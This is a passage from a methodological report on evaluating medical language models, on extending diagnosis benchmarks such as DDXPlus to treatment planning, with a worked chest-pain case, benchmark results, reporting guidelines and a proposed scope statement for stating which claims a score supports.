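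Outcome studies are expensive when failures are rare because they need so many patients. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failures from 2.0% to 1.8%. It would need more if it assigned clinicians to the groups rather than individual patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as death or hospitalization. Few developers could run a trial that large for every new model, so expert ratings will probably remain the main way to compare treatment plans.

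Those ratings could also help explain why treatment improves. At Penda, diagnosis and treatment improved together, which may mean that the tool improved treatment mainly by correcting diagnoses. Because the physicians rated both for each visit, researchers could estimate P(T | D) for the clinicians by counting treatment errors among visits with a correct diagnosis.

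## Can a diagnosis dataset be extended to test treatment planning?

Evaluators who already have a diagnosis dataset can add treatment questions to it instead of collecting new patients, but the new answers make it a new test. Even if doctors checked every diagnosis in the dataset, the treatment answers could be unsound, or the patient descriptions could lack facts needed to choose a treatment. In Kane's terms, the extended benchmark needs its own evidence for scoring, generalization and extrapolation.

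The work involves these steps:

1. Fix the moment at which the model has to decide.
2. Add the patient information that the decision depends on.
3. Remove later facts that give the answer away.
4. List acceptable and harmful actions.
5. Have qualified clinicians rate the actions, and measure how well they agree.
6. Decide how to score a plan that is only partly right.

### A 79-year-old woman with chest pain

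Fansi Tchango and colleagues print the record of one synthetic patient from DDXPlus, a dataset with no treatment field. She is 79, lives in North America, and has stabbing pain across her upper chest. The pain came on fast, and she rates it 7 out of 10. She has it even at rest, and exertion makes her symptoms worse. She smokes and has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease that narrows the airways. She has also had a spontaneous pneumothorax, in which air leaked into the space around a lung without an injury and the lung at least partly collapsed.

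Her true condition is another spontaneous pneumothorax, but the reference differential ranks it last of seven:

| Condition | Share |
|---|---|
| Unstable angina | 26.2% |
| Stable angina | 20.1% |
| Possible heart attack | 16.0% |
| Acid reflux | 14.5% |
| Pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) | 9.1% |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 8.2% |
| Spontaneous pneumothorax | 6.0% |

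A doctor who reviewed the case called the diagnosis rare but possible in a patient like her. Her lung disease makes it less surprising. *A National Evaluation of Intercostal Chest Drain Removal Strategies* covers 791 pneumothorax admissions to 27 British hospitals. In 63.5% of them, the patient had an underlying lung disease, most often COPD, and those patients had a median age of 66. This doesn't prove that the program's score of 6% is too low, because most 79-year-olds with chest pain have something else, but the score isn't a measured probability.

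### Fixing the moment of decision

The record doesn't say what stage of care the woman has reached. If she is at home describing her symptoms to a telemedicine service, the right answer is to send her to hospital. If she is in an emergency department and hasn't been tested, it is to order tests. Once her X-ray is available, it is to treat the collapsed lung, and when she is about to go home after treatment, it is to arrange follow-up. Two experts who are asked only "How should this patient be treated?" may disagree just because they imagined different stages.

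A useful extension could include two questions about her, one set on her arrival in the emergency department and one after the X-ray. On arrival, the safest first steps are much the same for all seven conditions. Doctors would measure her blood pressure, pulse and oxygen level, record an electrocardiogram (ECG), test her blood for signs of heart damage and order a chest X-ray. A model that ranked unstable angina first and ordered these tests would have the wrong top diagnosis but a safe plan.

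Another model might diagnose pneumothorax and recommend putting a drain into her chest immediately. The diagnosis would be right, but the plan could injure her. If the 6% were accurate, 94 of 100 such patients would get a drain they didn't need. However, if she were collapsing from a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air puts pressure on the heart, doctors would release the air without waiting for an X-ray.

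The treatments diverge once the test results are back. A heart attack is treated with drugs that prevent clotting, which would make a chest drain riskier. Acid reflux requires neither these drugs nor a drain.

### Adding what the record lacks

| Missing information | How it could change the plan |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure, pulse and oxygen level | Show whether she needs emergency treatment |
| ECG and blood test for heart damage | Help confirm or rule out a heart attack |
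| Chest X-ray or CT scan | Shows whether a lung has collapsed, on which side and how far |
| Current drugs | A blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding from a drain |
| Tendency to retain carbon dioxide | Affects how much oxygen is safe |
| Fitness for surgery, and her wishes | Affect how to prevent another collapse |

If DDXPlus covers a symptom and the patient's record doesn't list it, the patient doesn't have it. So when Fansi Tchango and colleagues used trained systems to question this woman, she denied being breathless, coughing or feeling dizzy. But DDXPlus has no field for oxygen level, so the absence of an oxygen level from her record doesn't mean that hers is normal.

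The added facts also have to fit together. DDXPlus draws most symptoms independently of one another once it has set the disease, age and sex. Adding facts the same way could produce a patient with a tension pneumothorax and normal blood pressure. It would be safer to have a clinician fill in the case, perhaps in several versions, with a small or large lung collapse and with or without a blood thinner. If the right plan differs between two versions and the model's plan doesn't, the model has probably failed to use the fact that changed.

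### Removing what gives the answer away

The evaluator has to hide the woman's true condition and the reference differential from the model. The model also shouldn't see the X-ray result when she first arrives. Even an empty field called "size of collapse" would reveal the diagnosis. Although her earlier pneumothorax is a strong clue, it should stay in the record because a doctor would know about it when she arrived.

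### Checking the answers against current guidelines

Under the *British Thoracic Society Guideline for pleural disease* (Roberts, Rahman and colleagues, 2023), a pneumothorax is secondary if the patient has an established lung disease, and can also count as secondary if the patient is a smoker over 50. The woman has COPD, so hers is secondary. The guideline suggests watching and waiting only for primary cases with minimal symptoms, so that option doesn't fit her.

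For patients like her, the guideline leans toward a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The size of the collapse no longer determines whether to intervene, but it affects whether a drain is safe to insert. A copy of the treatment pathway from NHS Scotland gives 2 cm on an X-ray as the usual minimum. A 3 cm collapse would therefore support a drain, while a 1 cm collapse might not.

An examiner could later ask whether her doctors should discuss surgery, without adding any facts to the case. Roberts and colleagues advise doctors to consider surgery after a second pneumothorax on the same side or a first on the other side. She has had one before, so this advice applies whichever lung has collapsed now. The examiner could not ask whether she should have surgery, because that depends on her fitness and wishes.

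The right answer can also depend on the guideline's date and country. *Management of the Secondary Spontaneous Pneumothorax* describes older British rules under which doctors would have drawn the air out with a needle if a patient like her was stable, not breathless, and had a collapse measuring 1 to 2 cm. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, notes that the United States has no recent guideline and that doctors there still use size to guide treatment. The patient lives in North America, so grading against a British answer key could count ordinary local care as wrong.

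The correct answer may change again. *Pragmatic non-inferiority Randomised trial Investigating Needle aspiration versus ChEst drain* is the protocol for a trial testing whether the simpler needle procedure works about as well as a drain in patients with lung disease. The answer key should therefore name the guideline and its date, and someone has to keep the key up to date.

Labeling harmful actions requires the same care. Sending her home with an antacid would be dangerous in any version of the case, but oxygen is harder to judge. BMJ Best Practice recommends high-concentration oxygen for pneumothorax except in patients at risk of retaining carbon dioxide. Some people with COPD have that risk, and her record doesn't say whether she does. Until the evaluator adds that fact, nobody can fairly label high-concentration oxygen as right or wrong for her.

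### Rating the actions and measuring agreement

The raters should include people who make these decisions, in this case emergency and lung specialists. They should rate the actions separately, without knowing which model proposed them. When rating the decision on arrival, they also shouldn't know her true condition. A rater who knows that her lung has collapsed may undervalue the ECG, although leaving it out would be a serious mistake at that point.

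Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement when most actions are acceptable. Suppose two doctors each rate 90 of 100 actions as acceptable and give the same rating to 86. Two raters who each accepted 90% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The doctors agree 86% of the time about which actions are unacceptable, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement.

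When raters disagree, the evaluator can ask what fact would change their minds. If both name the size of the lung collapse, the case is incomplete and the evaluator can add the size. If they disagree even with all the facts, as specialists might about whether to use a needle or a drain, the benchmark should accept both answers. Deleting every disputed action would also raise agreement, but it would leave only easy decisions in the test.

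### Scoring a plan that is partly right

Suppose the raters want five actions taken when the patient arrives and weight them by importance: vital signs (3 points), an ECG (3), a chest X-ray (3), a blood test for heart damage (2) and pain relief (1). Three invented models respond as follows.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis | Unstable angina | Unstable angina | Pneumothorax |
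| Wanted actions included | Vital signs, ECG, X-ray, blood test | Vital signs, ECG, blood test | Vital signs, X-ray, pain relief |
| Points out of 12 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Harmful action | None | None | Drain before the X-ray result |

Only Model C would get credit on a diagnosis benchmark, and it has the most dangerous plan. Model B's plan looks reasonable but could miss the collapsed lung. The evaluator should report harmful actions separately, because otherwise a model could offset a dangerous step in its score by adding many useful ones.

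Every model should be given the same X-ray before the next decision, even if it didn't order one. This prevents an early mistake from affecting the rest of the test, and it shows how well each model treats a patient once the diagnosis is clear.

A full plan at that stage also includes smaller parts. Roberts and colleagues recommend follow-up with a lung specialist, advice to stop smoking, and no flying until seven days after an X-ray shows that the lung has fully recovered. An answer that includes only the chest drain should get most of the credit, but one that leaves the lung untreated should fail even if its advice about flying is perfect.

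### Hospital records that contain both tasks

Hospital records contain both diagnoses and treatments, so an evaluator can extend a diagnosis dataset without inventing missing facts. MIMIC-CDM, a 2024 dataset, contains the records of 2,400 patients from MIMIC-IV with acute abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the colon) or pancreatitis. Models tested on it started with the patient's history, requested examinations and tests, and then gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

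The team kept the diagnosis hidden by excluding patients whose history mentioned it and showing only the findings from each scan, not the radiologist's conclusion. It took the possible treatments from guidelines and counted some, such as antibiotics for appendicitis, as essential for every patient. It counted others, such as an operation, as appropriate only if the patient had received them.

The team scored treatment only when the diagnosis was correct, so the results are close to P(T | D), the probability of correct treatment given a correct diagnosis. The team tested three versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023.

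| Correctly diagnosed patients | Recommended treatment | How often the models recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | Removing the appendix | 97% to 98% |
| Appendicitis | Antibiotics | 6% to 26% |
| Diverticulitis | Antibiotics | 86% to 97% |
| Diverticulitis with a perforated colon | Removing part of the colon | 0% to 22% |
| Pancreatitis | Fluids, pain relief and monitoring | 40% to 71% |
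| Pancreatitis with infected dead tissue | Drainage | 0% |

These models often gave the standard treatment for a disease but didn't adapt it to a severe case. The instruction to keep the treatment section "direct and to the point" may explain some of the omissions. A model that wrote only "appendectomy" might have mentioned antibiotics if asked for a full plan. The models are also too old for these rates to apply to current ones.

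*CLIBENCH* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses the same hospital database but covers many more diseases. It adds procedures, laboratory orders and prescriptions to the diagnoses, with roughly 1,000 hospital visits for each task. It removes later sections of the discharge notes, such as the updated drug list, to reconstruct what doctors knew at admission. It scores only the first batch of orders, because later orders depend on earlier results and the record shows results only for what the doctors actually did.

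CliBench gives credit at several levels of detail. These are the F1 scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did best on diagnosis, as percentages:

| Task | Broadest category | Most detailed level |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 73.2 | 27.6 |
| Procedures | 29.8 | 0.7 |
| Laboratory orders | 99.9 | 17.2 |
| Prescriptions | 77.1 | 47.4 |

GPT-4o's scores on the two tasks aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that it prescribed better than it diagnosed. The most detailed level for prescriptions is a chemical group of drugs, with no dose, while for diagnoses it is an exact code. The models also had test results from the whole stay for diagnosis, but only the admission record for prescribing. Ma and colleagues sampled the visits separately for each task, so the scores also don't show how often a model treats a patient well after diagnosing that patient correctly.

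The procedure scores are hard to interpret too. Ma and colleagues suggest that models have seen less text about procedures than about diseases and drugs. But the exact codes are also very specific. The code for a chest drain depends on which side of the chest it goes in, so "insert a chest drain" isn't enough to identify it. CliBench also scores a broader level, the first three characters of the code, but these would match even if the model had proposed draining the abdomen. Some reference answers may also be incomplete. CliBench takes procedures from the database's coded records, and the MIMIC-CDM team found that these often left out operations mentioned in the discharge summaries.

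### Limits that new labels don't remove

An extended dataset still contains only the patients its makers chose for a diagnosis test. When Fansi Tchango and colleagues built DDXPlus, they discarded every patient whose true disease was missing from the program's differential. A doctor might have to act for such a patient without the right diagnosis on the list, and adding treatment labels to the dataset would not restore those cases.

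The range of diseases also stays narrow. The program behind DDXPlus can consider 440 conditions, but the team kept only 49 in the differentials. This removed an average of 1.8 conditions from each differential, with a combined probability of about 10%. A test for one of the removed conditions might look unnecessary to someone who sees only the published list. MIMIC-CDM covers just four diseases, so it can't show how a model would treat the many other causes of abdominal pain.

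CliBench and MIMIC-CDM both reflect care at one hospital in Boston, where practice may differ from practice elsewhere for reasons unrelated to quality. *Pneumothorax*, a 2026 study of a single regional center, found that 73.3% of patients had a chest drain and 26.7% had no invasive treatment. It warns against treating this as evidence that drains are the best first treatment. A benchmark built from that center's records would still reward a model for choosing a drain most of the time. DDXPlus avoids this problem because its patients never received care, but its treatment answers would reflect the habits of whoever rated them. Using raters from several hospitals and countries would reduce this effect.

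### What an extension costs

Extending a dataset saves the work of finding or writing cases, but not the work of rating treatments. Suppose a benchmark has 100 patients with 40 possible actions each, and three clinicians rate every action. At 30 seconds per rating, the ratings take 100 hours whether the cases are old or new. If filling in an existing case takes half an hour and writing a new one takes an hour and a half, extending the dataset takes 150 hours in total and building a new one takes 250. The saving disappears if the old cases need so much repair that filling them in takes as long as writing new ones.

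The size of the original dataset hardly matters, because rating all 1.3 million DDXPlus patients in this way would take about 1.3 million hours, and an evaluator would have to select a few hundred. Hospital records are much easier to use on a large scale. CliBench has prescription data for more than 330,000 further visits that no clinician had to rate, and developers can use it for training. But those labels only record what doctors ordered, so they can't be used to tell which other orders would have been acceptable.

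Extending a diagnosis dataset makes the most sense when it already contains the right patients at roughly the point where the treatment decision is made. The case of the woman with chest pain could become a good test of emergency decisions after a few hours of expert work. A clinic that wants to know whether a model can adjust blood pressure drugs over several months should write new cases, because DDXPlus has no later visits and includes few of the patients the clinic would need.

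## How should evaluators report what a benchmark covers?

Many people will see only a paper's title, its abstract or a label on a leaderboard. If a diagnosis benchmark is labeled "clinical reasoning", a hospital director may take a model's score as evidence about treatment, even if the methods section describes the test accurately.

### What surveys of evaluation practice have counted

Several surveys show what LLM evaluations contain. None of them measured how often authors claim more than their tests support.

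Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of papers used exam-based benchmarks and the other 40% used hospital data. They complain about bold claims in this field, such as that models encode clinical knowledge or reason like physicians, but they didn't count the papers that make such claims.

A larger systematic review counted the tasks tested in 519 studies of LLMs in health care from January 2022 to February 2024. A study could fall under several tasks. Of these studies, 44.5% tested medical knowledge, such as answering exam questions, 19.5% tested diagnosis and 9.2% tested treatment recommendations. Only one study tested writing prescriptions, and only 5% used data from real patient care. Researchers therefore tested diagnosis about twice as often as treatment recommendations. This imbalance makes diagnosis scores a tempting substitute for treatment scores, but the review's counts don't show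 how many researchers used them that way.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks of all kinds from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined the ability they meant to measure, though almost half of those definitions were contested. The review counted 53.4% as presenting evidence of construct validity, which was generous because it included papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

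Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, sorted 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks by topic, type of patient and purpose, using GPT-5.2 for most queries and a rule-based program for the rest. Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of the queries, while chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Laboratory results appeared in only 5.2% of the queries. A benchmark with this mix offers few chances to test whether a model can adjust insulin or blood pressure drugs over time.

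The exact shares depend on how one counts. The team had split 857 case studies of Fitbit users into 3,271 separate queries, all labeled as sleep or fitness advice. Without those queries, the share for chronic disease would be 6.7%, still far below 39%. Rajkomar and colleagues also acknowledge that office visits are only a rough comparison. They did not test any models, so their figures show gaps in the evidence rather than poor model performance.

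Measuring overclaiming would require a different kind of survey. Two readers could list the tasks each paper tested, and two others could list the tasks its title and abstract say the model can do. The share of papers with at least one claimed but untested task would be a reasonable first estimate of how common overclaiming is.

### What reporting guidelines require

Many medical journals expect authors to follow reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should disclose. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest one for LLMs. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 32 apply to every study.

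Under TRIPOD-LLM, a paper's title should identify the task, target population and outcome. The introduction should explain the health care context, such as diagnostic or therapeutic use. Authors who evaluate an existing LLM should also describe who would use it and at what point in a patient's care. Another item covers how the metrics relate to the task the model would perform in practice.

That item comes close to linking a test to a claim. However, authors could satisfy it by writing that accurate diagnosis is relevant to good treatment, which is true but isn't evidence that the model can plan treatment. Gallifant and colleagues say that the checklist is not a tool for judging a study's quality.

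A study can follow the guideline and still have a title that is broader than its test. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* has a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist and clearly states its objective, which is to assess diagnostic accuracy and the quality of the models' reasoning. But readers can't tell from the title alone whether the "complex medical scenarios" included any choice of treatment.

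*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, a guideline for studies of chatbots that summarize medical evidence or give health advice. CHART requires authors to state their research question, define the reference standard, report potentially harmful responses and discuss the study's limitations and implications. It counts screening, diagnosis and treatment all as health advice, and none of its 39 subitems requires authors to limit the implications to the tasks they tested.

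STARD-AI has a narrower purpose. According to its protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, it adapts an older guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies to AI. Under the older guideline, authors already state a diagnostic test's intended use and clinical role, which helps people interpret its results. But a guideline for diagnostic accuracy doesn't cover the evidence needed for a claim about treatment.

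Other tools are for dataset makers. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets like the one for EarlyDx, in which makers answer standard questions, including which tasks the dataset should not be used for. But makers write a datasheet when they release the data, before others base claims on the scores.

Lee, Shin and Cho reviewed 55 medical benchmarks in *Structured Taxonomy and Framework for Developing Medical Benchmark in Large Language Models* and wrote a checklist of 24 questions for makers of new ones. One question is whether the benchmark includes several types of question, such as diagnosis, examination and treatment, and classifies them properly. With these labels, an evaluator could report a separate score for each type. But the checklist presents variety as desirable, so the makers of a good diagnosis-only benchmark would have to answer "no" or "not applicable". None of the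 24 questions is about which claims the scores support.

Rajkomar and colleagues want every health benchmark to come with a "Query Profile" that reports the topics, what users want to know, how much context they give, how complex and risky the cases are, and whether the queries include data such as laboratory results. They compare this to the rule that a clinical trial must report who took part. The profile describes the questions but not the grading. Two benchmarks with identical queries would have the same profile even if one graded only the diagnosis and the other graded the whole plan.

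The checklist by Bean and colleagues comes closest to what a treatment claim needs. To complete it, benchmark makers define the ability being tested, acknowledge the parts they leave out, measure its components separately, and explain why the tasks and metrics fit the definition. The checklist is mainly for people who design or adapt benchmarks, so a company that quotes somebody else's benchmark in a press release would have no reason to fill it in.

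An evaluator could therefore use all of these tools and still not state which claim a score supports and what evidence connects the score to that claim. Kane's interpretation-use argument requires this, but few people who report a benchmark score will write one in full. A short statement could cover the main points.

### Intended use in device regulation

Medical device regulators already require manufacturers to tie a product to a specific claim. In the United States, software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it for a stated intended use. Suppose the FDA has cleared a program that flags a possible collapsed lung on an X-ray. Selling it as a program that decides who needs a chest drain would be a new intended use, and the evidence from the first review wouldn't be enough.

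The 2014 framework for medical software from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, sorts products by how serious the patient's condition is and by what the software's output is for. The output can be used to treat or diagnose, to drive clinical management, or to inform it. Diagnosing and treating share a category because the framework sorts software by risk, not by skill. Two programs in the same risk category can still need completely different evidence, and the manufacturer has to describe what its program does.

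Evaluators can borrow a practice from medical device regulation, which is to state the claim first and then look for evidence that addresses it. Benchmarks are not medical devices, though, and no regulator checks what a research leaderboard claims to measure.

Evaluators can also learn from how the FDA establishes a product's intended use. The agency can consider advertising and other statements as well as the label, so a small-print disclaimer may not undo a treatment claim made in an advertisement. A paper title that includes "clinical decision-making" likewise makes a broad claim, even if readers learn from the limitations section that the test covered only diagnosis.

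### A scope statement

The following statement has nine entries. The example is for an evaluator who tested a model on DDXPlus, the dataset of synthetic patients with 49 possible diseases.

| Entry | What to write | Example for DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability the score is meant to measure | Diagnostic reasoning about 49 diseases connected with cough, sore throat or breathing problems |
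| Decision point | The moment in care at which the model answers | The record doesn't specify one. We treated it as a first interview, before any examination or test |
| Information given | What the model sees, and important facts it doesn't see | Age, sex, symptoms and medical history, but no vital signs, test results or patient preferences |
| Output asked for | What the model has to produce | A ranked list of diseases |
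| Reference answer | Where the correct answers come from | The disease used to generate the patient, and a differential diagnosis from a commercial program |
| Population | Whom the cases represent | Synthetic patients with ages and sexes drawn from New York State census data. Very rare diseases are more frequent than in reality |
| Claims supported | What the score is evidence for | How often the model identifies the generated disease, and how closely its list matches the program's, for patients of this kind |
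| Claims not supported | Nearby claims that people might infer | Accuracy with real patients, choosing tests or treatments, and deciding who needs hospital care |
| Evidence for extrapolation | Studies that support a claim about another task or setting | None |

Most of these entries repeat information from a good methods section, but putting them together makes the mismatches easier to see. The DDXPlus example shows that the record has no decision point, which a treatment question would need.

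Alaa and colleagues point out that MedQA doesn't specify a disease, a population or a demographic group. Someone who reports a MedQA score would have to fill in those entries with either "not specified" or a description based on the questions themselves. "Not specified" is useful to a children's hospital deciding whether the score applies to its patients.

The evaluator judges which claims a score doesn't support, and the statement should present those limits as the evaluator's judgment. For DDXPlus, an evaluator should write "we do not consider this score evidence about treatment" rather than "the makers exclude treatment".

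Evaluators cannot list every claim that a diagnosis score fails to support, such as that a model can perform surgery or write a discharge letter. They need only address the tasks that people are likely to assume the model can do, based on the title, the introduction or the product's marketing. For example, if a paper opens with the shortage of primary care doctors, it should say whether the model prescribed anything, ordered tests or decided who needed urgent care.

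"None" is an acceptable answer in the last row. If evidence exists, the entry should describe it in enough detail for others to judge which claims it supports. For example, an evaluator might write that specialists reviewed the same model version's plans for 200 emergency patients with chest pain and accepted 71% of the plans, with a 95% interval from 64% to 77%. The evaluator could then make a claim about treatment for such patients, but the specialists' ratings would be the support for it, and the DDXPlus score would add little.

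In the entry for supported claims, evaluators should also specify whether the claim is about a model's absolute performance or about which of several models is better. A diagnosis score can help a hospital choose which models to test on treatment planning, so evaluators shouldn't describe it as irrelevant to treatment either.

### Rewriting overbroad claims

Many people will never read the scope statement, so the sentences they do see have to be accurate on their own. The models and results in these examples are invented.

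An abstract might end like this:

> Model X achieved expert-level clinical reasoning on 900 real-world cases, demonstrating its potential for treatment planning.

Suppose the researchers gave the model summaries of published case reports and asked only for a diagnosis. They could write this instead:

> Given written summaries of 900 published case reports, Model X named the published diagnosis for 81% of them (95% interval 78% to 83%). We did not test treatment recommendations.

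The new version replaces "clinical reasoning" with what the model did. It drops "expert-level" because no experts worked on the same cases, and "real-world" because published case reports differ from ordinary visits. By writing "demonstrating" in the abstract, the researchers presented a guess about the model's potential for treatment planning as a finding. The model may well have that potential, and they can explain in the discussion why they think so.

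A company's release note might say:

> Version 4 makes better clinical decisions than Version 3, with an 8-point gain on our medical benchmark.

If the benchmark contains only diagnostic cases, a supported version would be:

> On 1,000 written cases, Version 4 named the correct diagnosis in 88%, up from 80% for Version 3. We have not compared the two versions' treatment plans.

The word "decisions" matters because a new version can diagnose better but plan worse. A clinic that already uses Version 3 to draft treatment plans might switch to Version 4 because of the original note. If the company has compared the two versions' plans, it should include the result in the release note, even if the result is disappointing. For example, it could report that specialists accepted 74% of Version 3's plans and 71% of Version 4's for the same 200 patients, and that the difference could be due to chance.

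A leaderboard has room for only a few words, such as:

> Clinical reasoning: 84.2

For a set of diagnostic exam questions, the label could be:

> Diagnosis from exam vignettes, % correct: 84

A second column headed "Treatment plans" would then read "not tested". The new label specifies both the output and the material, the two facts people most need to avoid a wrong inference. It also leaves out the decimal, because with about 1,300 questions the score is uncertain by roughly two points in either direction. This label would be wrong for the full MedQA, which includes some treatment questions. "Medical exam questions" would be accurate, but a separate score for each type of question would be better.

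### Separate scores instead of one average

*Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why separate scores are useful. The benchmark has 1,000 items at each of five levels, with comprehensive diagnosis at the third and treatment planning at the fourth, which Peng and colleagues call decision support. Of the 18 models they tested, those with special medical training tended to do better on tasks centered on diagnosis, while strong general models often did better on decision support and dialogue. They suggest sending questions that depend heavily on diagnosis to a specialist model and using general models for dialogue and supporting tasks. A hospital could not plan this from an average over the five levels, because the average would hide the difference between the two kinds of model.

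Even their fourth level mixes treatment tasks (recommending drugs and planning operations) with prediction tasks (predicting outcomes and estimating the risk that a patient will return to hospital). A model could do well at this level because it is good at predictions. An evaluator making a claim about treatment should therefore report the drug and surgery tasks separately.

The names of the levels can also mislead. Peng and colleagues match their levels to Miller's pyramid, a 1990 framework for assessing doctors. Its top level, "Does", refers to what a doctor does in practice. The matching benchmark level includes tasks such as holding a diagnostic conversation and writing a discharge summary. These may be hard, but a model can complete them without taking part in anyone's care. "Simulated dialogue and documentation" would be a clearer name for this level.

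Averages cause another problem when some results are missing. Suppose Models A and B both score 88% on diagnosis. Model B scores 60% on treatment, but Model A's developer skips that test. If a leaderboard averages whatever scores are available, Model A gets 88% and Model B gets 74%, so Model B ranks lower only because its developer ran an extra test. Counting the missing score as zero would instead rank Model A lower, even though it might plan treatment very well. The leaderboard should mark the missing score as "not tested" and not rank the models on treatment until both have taken the test.

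A combined score can make sense when a clinic wants one number for choosing among several models and knows how much it cares about each task. The clinic should choose the weights itself and keep the separate scores visible. If it weights diagnosis at 30% and treatment at 70%, Model B gets 0.3 × 88 + 0.7 × 60 = 68.4. A telemedicine service that leaves all prescribing to doctors would reasonably use different weights.

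### Reusing a dataset for another purpose

Researchers often have good reasons to use a dataset for something its makers didn't plan. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed took at least some items from existing benchmarks. They would rather see new datasets, but they recommend that anyone who reuses an old one say where the data came from, discuss the strengths and limitations of the original, explain each change, and compare results on the old and new versions.

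Suppose a team adds treatment questions to 300 DDXPlus patients, with specialists supplying the missing test results and rating the possible actions. The team should give the new benchmark its own name and scope statement, because under the name DDXPlus, people might assume that the treatment test covers about 1.3 million patients. The team should also report the models' diagnosis scores on the same 300 patients. If a model does much worse on treatment, others can then check whether it failed mostly on the patients it misdiagnosed.

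If a benchmark's makers warned against a use, evaluators who use it that way should mention the warning and explain what has changed. A warning about missing data may no longer apply once someone has added the data. If the problem remains, the evaluators should treat the work as exploratory and say so in the abstract.

Models are also more likely to have seen reused material during training, as Bean and colleagues point out. Adding new labels or a treatment question doesn't remove this risk, because a model that has memorized a published case report may be able to reproduce the treatment as well as the diagnosis.

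Some evaluators will want to use only part of a benchmark, such as its treatment questions. Lee and colleagues encourage benchmark makers to label specialties and question types to make this possible. The evaluator should then report the size of the subset, because it may be small. A model that answers 80 of 100 treatment questions correctly has a 95% interval from about 71% to 87%, however many diagnostic questions the full benchmark contains. The subset also has the same limits as the full benchmark if they come from its format, such as multiple choice.

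### Would anyone read or write such statements?

Scope statements might not make much difference, since researchers often ignore existing guidelines. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight studies, found only one that cited a guideline for reporting LLM research. None of the eight published its prompts in full. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to 23 studies of kidney medicine. Most described their background and objectives adequately, but few discussed how the LLM would be used in practice.

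These reviews examine whether authors follow guidelines, not whether readers pay attention to the information when it is there. Huo and colleagues are more hopeful and cite earlier guidelines that improved the quality of reporting. But a more complete paper can still mislead someone who reads only its title, so the rewritten sentences probably matter more than the table. A journalist or hospital manager who copies "named the published diagnosis in 81%" from an abstract will pass on an accurate claim even without reading the scope statement.

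Researchers could easily test whether this rewriting matters. They could randomly give hospital managers one of two abstracts about the same study, one with the overbroad sentence and one with the supported version, then ask them whether the study shows that the model can plan treatment. If both groups gave similar answers, the rewriting would not be worth much effort. A third group could receive the supported abstract plus the scope statement, which would show whether the statement changes managers' answers.

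The burden on authors is a more serious concern. A study of a medical chatbot may already fall under both TRIPOD-LLM (50 subitems) and CHART (39 subitems). *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use. Another long form would probably add to the burden.

The statement above has only nine entries, and authors can copy most of them from their methods section. The last three take some thought but don't require a new experiment. A benchmark's makers can also fill in the first six entries once, so that users only have to check them and add their own claims. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy their whole checklist. They suggest publishing the checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for each skipped item.

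Rajkomar and colleagues released a free tool that automatically sorts a benchmark's queries and could help with the entries for population and information given. In a sample of 80 queries, two physicians considered 97% of the tool's labels reasonable. Evaluators would still have to decide which claims their evidence supports.

A strict scope shouldn't prevent exploratory work, because it limits only the conclusions researchers can draw. A researcher can still ask a model to suggest treatments for DDXPlus patients to see what kinds of mistakes it makes. The paper could report that the model recommended antibiotics for several patients with viral infections, and propose a proper test. But it couldn't report that 70% of the plans were correct, because the dataset has no correct plans to compare them with.

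A paper that lists "none" under evidence for extrapolation may look weaker to a reviewer than a similar paper that omits the subject, even if neither has any evidence about treatment. That would give authors a reason to stay vague. Journals and leaderboards could largely remove this disadvantage by requiring the entry from everyone and telling reviewers that "none" is a normal answer for a diagnosis study.
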